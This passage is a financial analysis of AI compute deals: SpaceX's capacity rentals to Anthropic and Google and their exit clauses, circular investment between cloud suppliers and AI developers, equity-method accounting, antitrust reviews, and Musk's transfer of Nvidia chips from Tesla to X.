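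The remaining gap could have several causes. Anthropic was a much larger customer, and it took a site that SpaceX's own teams had found hard to use. Google signed a month later, after GPU rents had been rising all spring, and it could cancel if SpaceX delivered late. SpaceX would want to be paid for accepting that risk.

Both customers pay far more than a company that commits for years. At about 440 megawatts, Anthropic's June terms come to roughly $34 million per megawatt per year, while Microsoft pays IREN about $9.7 million per megawatt per year under its five-year contract in Texas. The comparison is crude because the contracts may measure power differently and include different equipment, but those differences don't easily explain a ratio of about 3.5. Microsoft agreed to pay in advance and wait for construction, whereas Anthropic got machines that were already running, at a time when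 it was turning customers away at peak hours.

Calculating an hourly price from the October terms would require a GPU count. If the original 325,000 GPUs still cost $1.25 billion a month, the remaining $1.85 billion a month would pay for about 480,000 more at Anthropic's June price, or about 220,000 more at Google's.

### What a 90-day exit means

In late May, Musk described the Anthropic deal on X as a 180-day lease, after which either side could cancel with 90 days' notice. He wrote that SpaceX "has not committed to leasing Colossus for years" and might need the compute back, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. He said that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. However, SpaceX's prospectus listed a monthly price until May 2029.

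Both descriptions are accurate in a sense. The contract ends in May 2029 if neither side cancels it. The first public version of the prospectus, which Willison quotes, mentioned only the 90 days' notice. An amended version of 1 June added that neither side could give notice in the first three months. Three months plus 90 days is about 180 days, which is probably what Musk meant. His description, read literally, would add another 90 days.

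Once notice is possible, the long end date protects neither company against a change in price. Let $p$ be the contract price per GPU-hour and $m$ the market price. Let $c_A$ be Anthropic's cost of moving its work elsewhere and $c_S$ SpaceX's cost of finding another tenant, both spread over the hours rented. Anthropic gains by leaving if $m + c_A < p$, and SpaceX gains by ending the deal if $m - c_S > p$. The price is therefore stable only while

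$$p - c_A \le m \le p + c_S$$

In a shortage, SpaceX can find another tenant quickly, so $c_S$ is small, while Anthropic has nowhere else to rent, so $c_A$ is large. SpaceX can then demand a higher price. In a glut, $c_S$ is large and $c_A$ is small, so Anthropic can demand a lower price.

In November, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya said on the podcast *All-In* that SpaceX could cancel its compute agreement with Anthropic when compute became scarce and offer Anthropic the same chips at two or three times the price, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026). He expected newly elected Democratic governors to slow the construction of data centres. Texas's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had campaigned for a pause on approving new ones. Musk replied that the cancellation clause works in both directions, because SpaceX's revenue would fall if compute became plentiful and cheap.

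Doubling the rent would be very hard for Anthropic to absorb, because the bill would rise to $6.2 billion a month, more than its average monthly revenue of $5.7 billion from July to September 2026. But the threat works only if SpaceX has another customer ready to pay. Very few companies could take over several hundred thousand GPUs at twice the current rent, and SpaceX would lose $3.1 billion in rent for every month the chips sat idle while it looked for one. A moderate increase seems more likely than the one Palihapitiya describes. A slowdown in Texas would also hurt SpaceX, which plans to spend more than $74 billion on new facilities there and in Arizona.

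The exit clause also makes the contracts' headline totals misleading. In June, the Anthropic and Google deals together appeared to be worth about $75 billion in revenue. Cape Fear Advisors estimated that the two customers were committed to paying at most about $9 billion. Counting the full fee for every month before each customer's earliest possible exit gives a higher maximum of about $13 billion, which is still less than a fifth of the headline total.

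The October terms bind both companies for longer. Under the June terms, either could have left by early November 2026, but now each must wait until about April 2027 to leave one agreement and the end of May to leave the other. From December until those dates, Anthropic must pay between $12 billion and $19 billion, depending on how the monthly fee is split between the agreements. That is only 10 to 15% of the $120.5 billion maximum. The longer minimum gives Anthropic a more secure supply through the winter and SpaceX a guaranteed return on newly installed machines, at least for a few months.

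SpaceX already has the right to take capacity back under the notice clause. It has to wait out the initial period and the 90 days' notice, but does not have to show that it needs the chips for Grok.

### Depending on a rival

SpaceX's third-quarter report attributes 34.5% of its $14.6 billion revenue, or about $5.0 billion, to an unnamed "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. Anthropic spent nearly the same amount, $5.0 billion, on short-term compute that quarter, so SpaceX probably supplied almost all of that capacity and received about half of Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure. SpaceX's share of Anthropic's computing power would be smaller, because short-term capacity costs more.

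Anthropic's dependence on SpaceX grows when the October terms take full effect. At $3.1 billion a month, a year of this capacity costs about $37 billion. By comparison, Anthropic expects its longer-term committed contracts to cost about $45.8 billion in the year to September 2027, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Another $213.8 billion of its arrangements depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or include a right to terminate, and Anthropic expects only $4.3 billion of that to fall due by the end of September 2027. If SpaceX gave notice at the first opportunity, Anthropic would lose the chips in April and May 2027, before most of the possible replacements had arrived.

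Losing the rented capacity would quickly hurt Anthropic's customers. Anthropic could replace part of it piece by piece at smaller sites, but a large new data centre takes about two years, far longer than 90 days. Forlini reports that Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres, but these will not help by the spring.

Every large customer of a cloud company faces some risk of this kind, but here the supplier's chief executive also competes with the customer and has attacked it in public. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) contrasts Musk's criticism of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, with the $120.5 billion that his company stands to earn from Anthropic. In July he said that he would not sabotage Anthropic, according to Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026). SpaceX's finances offer Anthropic more reassurance than that promise, since SpaceX would have to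 replace over a third of its revenue if it lost Anthropic as a customer.

The chips could also go offline against both companies' wishes. In July 2026 a lawsuit sought a court order to make SpaceX shut down gas turbines that power Colossus 2, alleging that it was running them without the required permits. 钛媒体's *SpaceX旗下Colossus数据中心遭关停令，450亿美元协议面临风险* reported that a shutdown could endanger part of Anthropic's supply. A developer that rents capacity is exposed to the owner's legal problems and has little control over how the owner handles them.

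In November, reports suggested that Anthropic could stop renting chips from SpaceX after mid-2027. Musk answered that SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back but he expected the opposite. He is in a stronger position than in May. SpaceX had installed about 1.7 gigawatts by the end of September, and he expected 2.5 to 3 gigawatts by the end of the year and about 10 more in 2027. Construction on that scale would give Grok plenty of computing power without the chips Anthropic rents, but it would also leave SpaceX with far more capacity to fill if Anthropic left.

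### Anthropic's talks with Meta

In June 2026 Anthropic also approached another rival, Meta, about using a data centre in Georgia, according to ServerNews' *Anthropic ведёт переговоры с Meta об аренде её вычислительных мощностей* (2026), which cites The New York Times. Milwaukee Sun's *Meta in talks to lease AI computing power to Anthropic* reports that the deal would have been worth up to $10 billion over two years. That is about $420 million a month, a third of what Anthropic was then paying SpaceX.

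The talks were at an early stage in July, and no public report of a signed contract has followed. Meta is also missing from the list of suppliers that Parekh (2026), in *AI*, drew from Anthropic's draft prospectus in October. The list includes Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Nscale, Lambda and a group of unnamed cloud companies. Meta could be one of the unnamed companies if the deal was small, but a $10 billion deal would probably have attracted attention. By October, Anthropic had also added far more capacity from SpaceX than it had discussed with Meta.

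Even without a deal, the talks show how unevenly compute can be distributed within one company. Meta had agreed to rent about $35 billion of capacity from CoreWeave, much of it for future delivery, while discussing renting its own machines to Anthropic. This makes sense if Meta expected too much capacity in 2026 and 2027 and too little afterwards, or if the Georgia site did not suit its planned work. Renting to outsiders would also have put Meta in competition with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, as BNN Bloomberg's *Meta in talks to rent some of its billions in AI infrastructure* (2026) points out.

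### Why SpaceX rents to its competitors

Alderson considers three explanations for SpaceX's rental business and concludes that all three probably apply: a shortage of compute, an advantage in building data centres, and financial engineering before the share sale. Events since June make it possible to weigh these explanations and a fourth, that SpaceX is retreating from frontier AI.

The evidence for a shortage is strong. Anthropic had been limiting its subscribers' use at busy hours, and it agreed to pay several times the price of a long contract. Google, which designs its own AI chips and runs one of the largest clouds, also rented from a competitor, and its cloud division said the deal would help it meet demand. Anthropic then more than doubled its order. A shortage explains why the customers paid so much, but not why SpaceX, which has its own models to train, was willing to rent out capacity.

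Idle machines explain that better, at least for the first deal, because a company with a half-used site has a strong incentive to rent out the rest. SpaceX's AI business, which includes the social network X, had an operating loss of $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025. The June terms with Anthropic alone were worth $15 billion a year, more than the $12.7 billion SpaceX spent on equipment and construction for AI in 2025.

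The later deals look more like a deliberate business. Musk said in November that SpaceX was earning $50 billion a year from an investment of $35 billion. That revenue figure matches the contracts, under which Anthropic, Google and Reflection would together pay $4.17 billion a month, or $50 billion a year, at full rates.

The investment figure is harder to accept. SpaceX spent $36.3 billion on its AI business from the start of 2025 to June 2026, counting the $15.8 billion that S&P Global (2026) reports for the second quarter. Some of that paid for machines that SpaceX uses itself. But SpaceX also had to spend more after June to deliver the capacity it had promised for the autumn, and the $50 billion is revenue, before the costs of electricity, staff, interest and wear. The rentals are probably very profitable while rents stay this high, though less so than Musk's comparison implies. Building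 quickly is most profitable when other companies are waiting for capacity, and SpaceX brought the first part of Colossus 2 into service in 91 days.

The deals were well timed for SpaceX's share sale, which was to raise about $75 billion. SpaceX announced the Anthropic deal two weeks before it published its prospectus, and the Google deal a week before it completed the sale. At the full fee, Anthropic's June contract would bring in $3.75 billion a quarter, while SpaceX's AI business had earned only $818 million in the first quarter of 2026. Investors who saw the headline totals but missed the exit clauses could easily have overestimated how much of the money was certain. The Securities and Exchange Commission asked SpaceX why it had not filed the contracts.

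However, the deals grew after June, when they should have faded if they had been mainly for show. SpaceX signed Reflection after pricing its shares, expanded the Anthropic contract through October and collected about $5 billion from Anthropic in one quarter. It then reported its first profit as a public company, which Parekh attributes to the AI business. The share sale is a poor explanation for why the contracts exist, though it may have affected when SpaceX signed them and how heavily it publicized them.

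The hardest question to judge is whether SpaceX is retreating from the frontier. By late November it was earning more than half of its revenue by renting compute to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). Musk had sidelined internal projects such as Grok Imagine, which generates images and video, and warned engineers that wasting GPUs could cost them their jobs. SpaceX's engineers now compete for chips with customers who pay several dollars an hour for each one, so the company can see how much rent it gives up to run an experiment. A developer that keeps renting out chips it could use itself will train fewer and smaller models than its hardware allows.

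Other decisions, however, suggest that SpaceX still intends to develop Grok. It kept Colossus 2 for training Grok 5 when it rented out Colossus 1. It also agreed to merge with Cursor, whose coding software produces data that SpaceX wants for training Grok. And it insisted on short notice periods, whereas a company that no longer needed the chips would prefer customers who could not leave early.

This evidence suggests that SpaceX has not abandoned its own models but has made them compete with its tenants for compute. It will first face a real choice between them in early 2027, when it can give Anthropic notice. If SpaceX needs the chips for Grok by then, it will have to give up as much as $37 billion a year in rent.

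## Suppliers that also own shares in the developer

SpaceX would lose rent if it ended its contracts with Anthropic. Amazon and Google would also damage their own investments by cutting Anthropic off, because they own shares in it. When Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Both also sell compute to Anthropic, resell its Claude models for a fee and offer competing models of their own.

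When a supplier invests in a developer and sells it chips, the developer gets the chips and the money to pay for them at the same time. This makes the supplier's revenue harder to interpret, because some of it may be the supplier's own investment coming back.

### How the money moves

In an invented example, a supplier pays $10 billion for 10% of a developer, and the developer commits to spend $30 billion on the supplier's cloud over five years. In the first year, the developer receives $4 billion from customers and spends $6 billion on compute and $2 billion on staff and other costs. At the end of the year, a new investor buys $2 billion of shares at twice the price per share that the supplier paid.

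| Step ($ billion) | Developer's cash | Supplier's cash | What the supplier reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier buys 10% of the developer | +10 | −10 | An asset worth 10 |
| Customers pay the developer | +4 | 0 | Nothing |
| Developer pays staff and other costs | −2 | 0 | Nothing |
| Developer pays for compute | −6 | +6 | Revenue of 6 |
| Supplier pays to run the data centres | 0 | −4 | Costs of 4 |
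| New investor buys shares at double the price | +2 | 0 | A gain of 10 |
| Total | +8 | −8 | Profit of 12 |

The supplier reports a $12 billion profit in a year when its cash fell by $8 billion. The example leaves out the cost of building the data centres, which would widen that gap.

Only the money from customers and the new investor comes from outside the two companies. After paying its other costs, the developer can cover $2 billion of its $6 billion compute bill with customers' money. The other $4 billion comes from the supplier, which gets it back as revenue.

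More generally, let $B$ be the compute bill, $C$ the developer's other costs, $R$ its revenue from customers and $s$ the supplier's share of all the money investors have put in. If the developer uses customers' money for its other costs first, the cash that returns to the supplier is

$$s \times \max(0,\ B + C - R)$$

as long as the shortfall is no larger than the compute bill. If customer revenue rises to $8 billion in the second year and costs stay the same, the result is zero, and customers are paying for everything. The same contract can therefore be circular in one year and ordinary in the next.

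### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft has invested in OpenAI since 2019. It has committed $13 billion in total, of which it had paid $11.7 billion by the end of 2025, according to Game Industry Library. OpenAI reorganised its for-profit business in October 2025, and Microsoft (2025) announced that it held roughly 27% of the reorganised business, worth about $135 billion. Its stake has probably fallen since, because OpenAI has raised more money from others.

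In the same agreement, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it bid for OpenAI's new computing work before any other supplier could take it.

Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their arrangement again in April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud company, though they will normally appear first on Azure. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reports that OpenAI also pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue until 2030, up to a total that neither company has disclosed.

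Under the earlier terms, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would have ended once an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (loosely, AI that matches people at most work). The analysis firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) points out that the new terms drop this condition. Microsoft therefore has a claim on OpenAI's sales even when OpenAI runs its models on another company's machines.

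OpenAI has become one of Microsoft's largest sources of revenue. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 and was still owed $6.0 billion at the end of that year, according to Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*. The total includes Microsoft's 20% share of OpenAI's revenue, but that share would be only about $2.6 billion based on OpenAI's 2025 revenue, so most of the $24.1 billion was probably payment for cloud services. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought in another $10 billion in the following quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue.

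Amazon has since made a similar deal with OpenAI. Under the terms they reached in February 2026, Amazon could put as much as $50 billion into the developer, which in turn added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud, according to Index.vn.

### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by June 2026, with $8 billion in convertible notes and $10 billion in preferred stock, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares, often at a price fixed in advance. Google had invested about $23 billion before Anthropic's listing and bought another $10 billion of shares alongside it.

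In return, Anthropic has committed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036 and Google at least $121.3 billion by July 2033. Sean calculates that these commitments average about $11.0 billion a year for Amazon and $16.5 billion a year for Google over the length of each contract.

Both investors have promised more money, on different conditions. Amazon has $15 billion left in a facility that expires 30 months after the listing, and the money becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity. This resembles the invented example, because the supplier's cash arrives at about the same time as its bills. Amazon also has some control over when the money becomes available, since it decides how quickly to build.

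*Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google's April 2026 commitment was for $10 billion immediately and $30 billion later if Anthropic reached certain milestones. Google can tie the $30 billion to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), which cites contracts that Anthropic filed. Anthropic redacted the targets. Funding on these terms is least likely to arrive when slow sales have left Anthropic short of cash, so the full $30 billion should not be counted as a reserve for bad times.

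Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic despite a 12% cap on its stake, because the cap restricts only how many of Amazon's notes can turn into shares at any one time. According to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding it Up: What Each Buyer Received*, Amazon's notes carry $6.2 billion of debt and convert at about $3.37 a share into 1.84 billion shares. At the listing, 293 million of those shares converted. The rest became new notes, which convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap. Anthropic repays any unconverted notes in cash when they fall due.

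The two percentages probably use different share counts. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 14.6% of the 13.2 billion existing shares, but about 10.7% of the 18.1 billion that would exist if Anthropic issued every share it could under its staff plans and notes. Without the cap, Amazon would own 23.6%. The shares Amazon cannot yet claim are worth about $128 billion at the listing price of $83.

Google can own at most 15% of Anthropic in total, according to court documents reported by Nolan. If Google's latest purchase had taken it past a contractual threshold, Google would have bought fewer shares and lent Anthropic the rest of the money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

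### Nvidia, AMD and the developers that buy their chips

Seven of Anthropic's suppliers together bought $26.0 billion of its shares at the listing, including $10.0 billion by the chipmaker Nvidia and $2.5 billion by the chipmaker AMD. All seven paid the same $83 a share as the public, so they received no discount in exchange for supplying chips.

AMD bought its shares as part of a commitment to invest up to $5.0 billion, made in its July hardware supply agreement with Anthropic. Nvidia bought less than 1% of Anthropic for $10.0 billion, probably to fulfil a pledge from late 2025, though neither company explicitly links the two in its filings.

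The money Nvidia invests in a developer usually returns to it less directly than Amazon's does. The developer pays a cloud company, which buys GPUs from Nvidia. Other companies keep some of the money at each stage, and no single contract covers all the payments, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much of Nvidia's investment comes back as sales.

In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a non-binding letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. In February 2026, Nvidia instead agreed to put $30 billion into OpenAI's funding round.

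AMD's October 2025 deal with OpenAI instead lets the developer buy shares in its supplier. OpenAI agreed to install 6 gigawatts of AMD chips, and AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about 10% of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI earns that right in stages as it buys more chips and as AMD's share price reaches set targets. The arrangement works like a discount for OpenAI that grows with AMD's share price. AMD's other shareholders bear the cost because the new shares dilute their stakes.

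| Supplier and developer | Supplier's investment | Developer's commitment to the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13 billion committed | $250 billion of extra Azure services |
| Amazon and OpenAI | Up to $50 billion | $138 billion in all |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $18 billion, with $15 billion more available | At least $110 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | About $33 billion, with more tied to targets | At least $121.3 billion |
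| Microsoft and Anthropic | $5 billion pledged in 2025; bought $1 billion of shares at the listing | At least $47.2 billion |
| AMD and Anthropic | $2.5 billion of up to $5.0 billion | More than $20 billion |

### When a shareholder has significant influence

An investor has significant influence over a company when it can affect the company's operating and financial decisions without controlling them. US accounting standards presume this influence once the investor holds 20% of the votes. The range is usually 20% to 50%, according to Tom's Hardware, since a larger holding normally means control.

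The presumption can be wrong in either direction. An investor with fewer votes may still have significant influence if it has a board seat, helps set policy, does a lot of business with the company, exchanges managers with it or supplies technology it depends on.

An investor with significant influence over a company normally uses the equity method, recording its share of the company's profits and losses. That also makes the two companies related parties. US standards separately treat an owner of more than 10% of the votes as a related party.

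The choice of accounting method can determine whether the supplier records a gain or a loss. The supplier in the invented example owned 10% and recorded a $10 billion gain when the share price doubled. If it had owned 25% and used the equity method, it would have recorded a $1 billion loss as its share of the developer's $4 billion loss that year. It could still have recorded some gain on the new investor's purchase, because selling new shares at a higher price raises the value of existing owners' stakes.

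Microsoft uses the equity method for OpenAI. Its annual report for the year to June 2025 showed $4.7 billion of other expenses, mostly losses on equity-method investments, but did not name OpenAI there or call it a related party, according to Tom's Hardware. After OpenAI reorganised later in 2025, Microsoft reported that the investment had instead added $7.6 billion to its net income from October to December.

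Amazon instead records changes in the price of its Anthropic stock. Lichtenberg puts its private-investment gains from January to September 2026 at $62.9 billion, mostly from Anthropic. That is more than three times the cash Amazon has put into Anthropic. Anthropic has to record corresponding losses for some of these gains. It lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, including $72.4 billion in non-cash losses from increases in the value of its notes and similar instruments.

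Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which have the same economic rights as the public's shares but almost no votes. So neither investor reaches the 10% or 20% voting threshold, however much of Anthropic's value it owns. A company owned by Anthropic's seven founders holds 50.1% of the general voting power.

Giving up votes costs these investors little money. Class N shares generally become voting shares when their owner sells them to an unconnected buyer, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so Amazon can sell them at the price of voting shares. The caps stop a holding from growing automatically as notes convert, and they limit how much an investor would control if its shares ever gained votes.

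Accounting standards also list business ties and technical dependence as evidence of significant influence, and Anthropic has such ties to Amazon and Google. It buys huge amounts of compute from both and uses chips that they design. Sales through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft produced 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. However, the founders could use their votes to refuse most of an investor's requests. Amazon and Google's lack of votes makes it reasonable for them to avoid the equity method, although their business with Anthropic still sets them apart from ordinary shareholders.

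### What competition authorities found

In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet and Anthropic to hand over information. A year later, its staff reported that the cloud companies had received shares in the developers and rights to part of their revenue, along with some rights to be consulted, to control certain decisions or to be an exclusive supplier. The developers also had to spend much of the money they received on the investor's cloud.

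The staff identified three possible harms. Other developers might find it harder to get chips and engineers, the partners might find it costly to switch clouds, and the cloud companies might learn sensitive technical and business information that their competitors could not get. The staff did not conclude that any company had broken the law.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed all three partnerships and opened a full investigation into none of them:

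- **Amazon and Anthropic (September 2024).** Anthropic's UK sales and the companies' combined market share were too small for the authority to have jurisdiction.
- **Google and Anthropic (November 2024).** Google had not gained "material influence", the lowest level of influence that UK merger law covers.
- **Microsoft and OpenAI (March 2025).** Microsoft had held material influence since 2019, but the authority did not find that this had grown into control.

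In 2024, the European Commission similarly found that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI, so EU merger rules did not apply. But it continued to ask about the exclusive terms between the two companies.

These decisions mostly settled whether merger law applied, and did not establish that the partnerships were harmless. Most of the investment also came later. Amazon has since more than doubled its investment in Anthropic, and Google made its commitment of up to $40 billion in April 2026. The UK sales threshold is now £100 million a year, roughly 0.2% of Anthropic's current annual revenue, so a new transaction would almost certainly pass the test that ended the Amazon review. The authority would still have to find material influence, and non-voting shares make that harder.

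In a case about internet search, the US Justice Department asked a court in 2024 to make Google sell its AI investments, but dropped the request in March 2025. Microsoft and OpenAI have since removed the right of first refusal and the exclusive licence by agreement, which partly addresses the concern about switching. Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission when it began its inquiry, told Axios in November 2026 that the cloud companies' stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

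### The charge of circular financing

Critics argue that a supplier's sales to a company it finances are poor evidence of demand. Newsquawk's *Microsoft (MSFT) says AI sales mostly come from OpenAI, according to disclosures* notes that OpenAI accounts for about 70% of Microsoft's AI sales and argues that Microsoft finances part of that revenue. The sales also support the developer's valuation, which gives the supplier a gain on its shares and makes further investment easier to justify.

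The danger is greatest in a downturn. If OpenAI could not pay, Microsoft would lose revenue, the value of its shares in OpenAI and any unpaid bills at the same time, and would be left with data centres it had built for OpenAI's work. Telecoms equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel suffered similar losses around 2000, after they lent start-up telephone companies money to buy their products. The exposure is also concentrated in two customers, OpenAI and Anthropic, which accounted for about half of the $2 trillion in future orders at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle in spring 2026, according to The Decoder.

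Defenders of these suppliers point to demand from the developers' customers. Ojha argues in *Anthropic's Compute Speedrun* that Anthropic was limiting use of Claude Code because demand exceeded what its chips could handle. Anthropic's usage grew 80-fold in the year to the first quarter of 2026.

The cash figures support this reply in Anthropic's case. Its revenue comfortably exceeds its compute and infrastructure costs. It had raised about $141 billion from investors and still held about $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz. Since Anthropic kept over 90% of that money, it cannot have sent much of it back to its suppliers.

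OpenAI's position is weaker. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up: The Judgment Calls*, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, and it paid close to half of those costs to Microsoft. Even if OpenAI had spent all its revenue on its Microsoft bill, investors would have had to cover the remaining $3 billion or so, plus all of OpenAI's other costs.

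Much of that investors' money did not come from Microsoft, however. Microsoft had paid $11.7 billion into OpenAI since 2019, less than half of what it recorded from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 alone. OpenAI's revenue also came mostly from independent sources, with Microsoft and the Japanese investor SoftBank, another shareholder, supplying only about 9% of it.

So most of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI is not circular, but the revenue is still fragile because it depends on investors of every kind continuing to fund a company whose costs in 2025 were more than twice its sales. Anthropic's suppliers face that risk later, if at all, because Anthropic's commitments rise steeply after 2027 and its revenue has to rise with them.

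### Lock-in

A minimum-spending contract can keep a developer with its supplier even when a competitor is cheaper, as long as the developer hasn't reached the minimum. Suppose a developer has promised to spend $6 billion a year with one cloud company but has only $5 billion of work there. Moving $1 billion of that work to another supplier would increase the developer's total bill, however little the new supplier charged, because the developer would still have to pay the first company the full $6 billion.

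Technical choices also make it harder to leave a cloud supplier. Engineers tune a model's software to particular chips, and Google's and Amazon's chips are available mainly from those companies and their partners. Selling through the cloud companies' marketplaces adds a commercial tie, since the cloud company bills the customer and can see what Anthropic charges. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its cloud partners "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It also warns that they may give priority to their own needs or to competitors they have invested in, which for Amazon would include OpenAI.

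Anthropic and OpenAI both now buy computing power from several suppliers. Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google and Amazon come to $231 billion, about a quarter of its total signed commitments. In April 2026, Anthropic described Claude as the only frontier model available on all three of the largest clouds. Payments to Microsoft made up about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025, but Azure accounts for only about 35% of the $710 billion OpenAI has since agreed to spend with Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and CoreWeave.

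Buying from several suppliers protects a developer against one of them raising prices or failing to deliver. It protects less against a general loss of confidence in AI companies, because Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia each own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic and would lose money on both at once. Anthropic also depends on Google more than the minimum suggests, because it leases Google-designed chips through a financing company and expects to take many more starting in 2028.

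## Sharing hardware among companies with the same controlling owner

Google owns only part of Anthropic, so if Google overcharges Anthropic for compute, Anthropic's other shareholders lose money. Google DeepMind has no outside shareholders because Google's parent, Alphabet, owns all of it. DeepSeek and xAI have also used hardware from companies that their founders ran. Only xAI benefited at the possible expense of another company's public shareholders, those of the carmaker Tesla, who owned no part of xAI.

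### Google DeepMind, DeepSeek and xAI

When Google uses a chip to train DeepMind's Gemini models, it gives up the rent it could have earned from a cloud customer such as Anthropic. But every Alphabet shareholder owns the same percentage of DeepMind as of the rest of the company, so each bears the lost rent and benefits from Gemini in the same proportion. A poor decision about how to use the chip therefore hurts all shareholders in proportion to their holdings.

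DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund manager in Hangzhou. Liang Wenfeng, who co-founded High-Flyer, set up DeepSeek in 2023. DeepSeek did its early work on a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs that High-Flyer had already built and used to develop trading strategies. Liang controlled both companies, and neither had public shareholders. High-Flyer's clients owned the money in its funds but not the company or its chips. They could have been harmed if High-Flyer had charged the cluster's cost to the funds or neglected its trading research, but there is no public evidence that it did either.

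Tesla has been a listed company since 2010, while xAI was a private company with its own investors. Elon Musk ran both. Suppose company A supplies company B with compute worth $V$ more than B pays for it. Someone who owns a share $a$ of company A and a share $b$ of company B gains

$$(b - a) \times V$$

An Alphabet shareholder has the same percentage stake in both sides of a transfer within Alphabet, so the net gain is zero. Musk owns about 22% of Tesla, according to *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders* (Dow, 2026). If he owned half of another company and Tesla gave it $100 million of value, he would lose $22 million through Tesla and gain $50 million through the other company, for a net gain of $28 million. Tesla's other shareholders would lose $78 million.

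Musk also has a strong reason to want Tesla to do well. Tesla's *Form 10-K/A*, an April 2026 amendment to its annual report, lists a 2025 performance award of 423.7 million restricted shares, about 11% of the company, which he earns only if Tesla meets its targets. However, delaying one shipment of chips by a few months would hardly affect targets set years ahead.

### Twitter's chips and Oracle's cloud

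Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and later renamed it X. He founded xAI in March 2023, and Business Insider reported the next month that he had bought about 10,000 GPUs for an AI project at Twitter. According to CNBC, xAI used some of X's data-centre capacity to train and run its Grok models.

X and xAI had different investors, so X's investors could lose out if xAI paid X too little. In November 2023 Musk said that X's investors would own 25% of xAI. With that stake, they would together recover about 25 cents of every dollar of value that X gave away to xAI.

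xAI also rented chips from Oracle. Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison, announced the contract in September 2023, and Musk later wrote that xAI had rented 24,000 H100s from Oracle and trained Grok 2 on them. This was closer to an ordinary cloud contract, although Ellison had invested $1 billion in Musk's purchase of Twitter and had been a Tesla director until 2022. In July 2024 Musk said that xAI would build its next cluster itself, because it had to move faster than its competitors. That cluster became Colossus 1.

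### The Nvidia chips reserved for Tesla

In June 2024 CNBC reported on internal Nvidia emails about chips that Tesla had ordered. According to a memo from December 2023, Musk had redirected 12,000 H100s from Tesla to X. In exchange, Tesla would get the 12,000 H100s that X had ordered for delivery in January and June 2024. CNBC calculated that the swap delayed more than $500 million of Tesla's GPUs by months, and reported that the chips went to X and xAI.

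Musk replied that Tesla "had no place to send the Nvidia chips to turn them on", so they would have sat in a warehouse. He said an extension to Tesla's Texas factory was almost complete and would house 50,000 H100s.

His earlier comments both support and weaken this reply. In April 2024 he told Tesla's investors that a shortage of training compute had held the company back for a while but no longer did, and that Tesla had 35,000 H100s working. Tesla was therefore probably installing GPUs around the time of the swap and may have been short of them. But those 35,000 could also have filled all the space that had power and cooling. Without Tesla's installation records, outsiders cannot tell whether it could have used any of the 12,000.

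By a rough calculation, the earlier delivery dates were worth about $92 million. At an assumed rent of $3 per GPU-hour, 12,000 H100s would earn about $26 million a month, and Tesla waited three and a half months on average if half of the replacement chips arrived in January and half in June.

If Musk was right about the building, Tesla lost little or nothing by waiting, while X still gained something valuable. Two unconnected companies could both have benefited from any price between Tesla's loss and X's gain, here between zero and $92 million. No payment to Tesla for the earlier dates has become public. Musk's reply may therefore show that the swap did Tesla no harm, but it does not explain why X should have received the whole benefit.

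### X, xAI and SpaceX become one company

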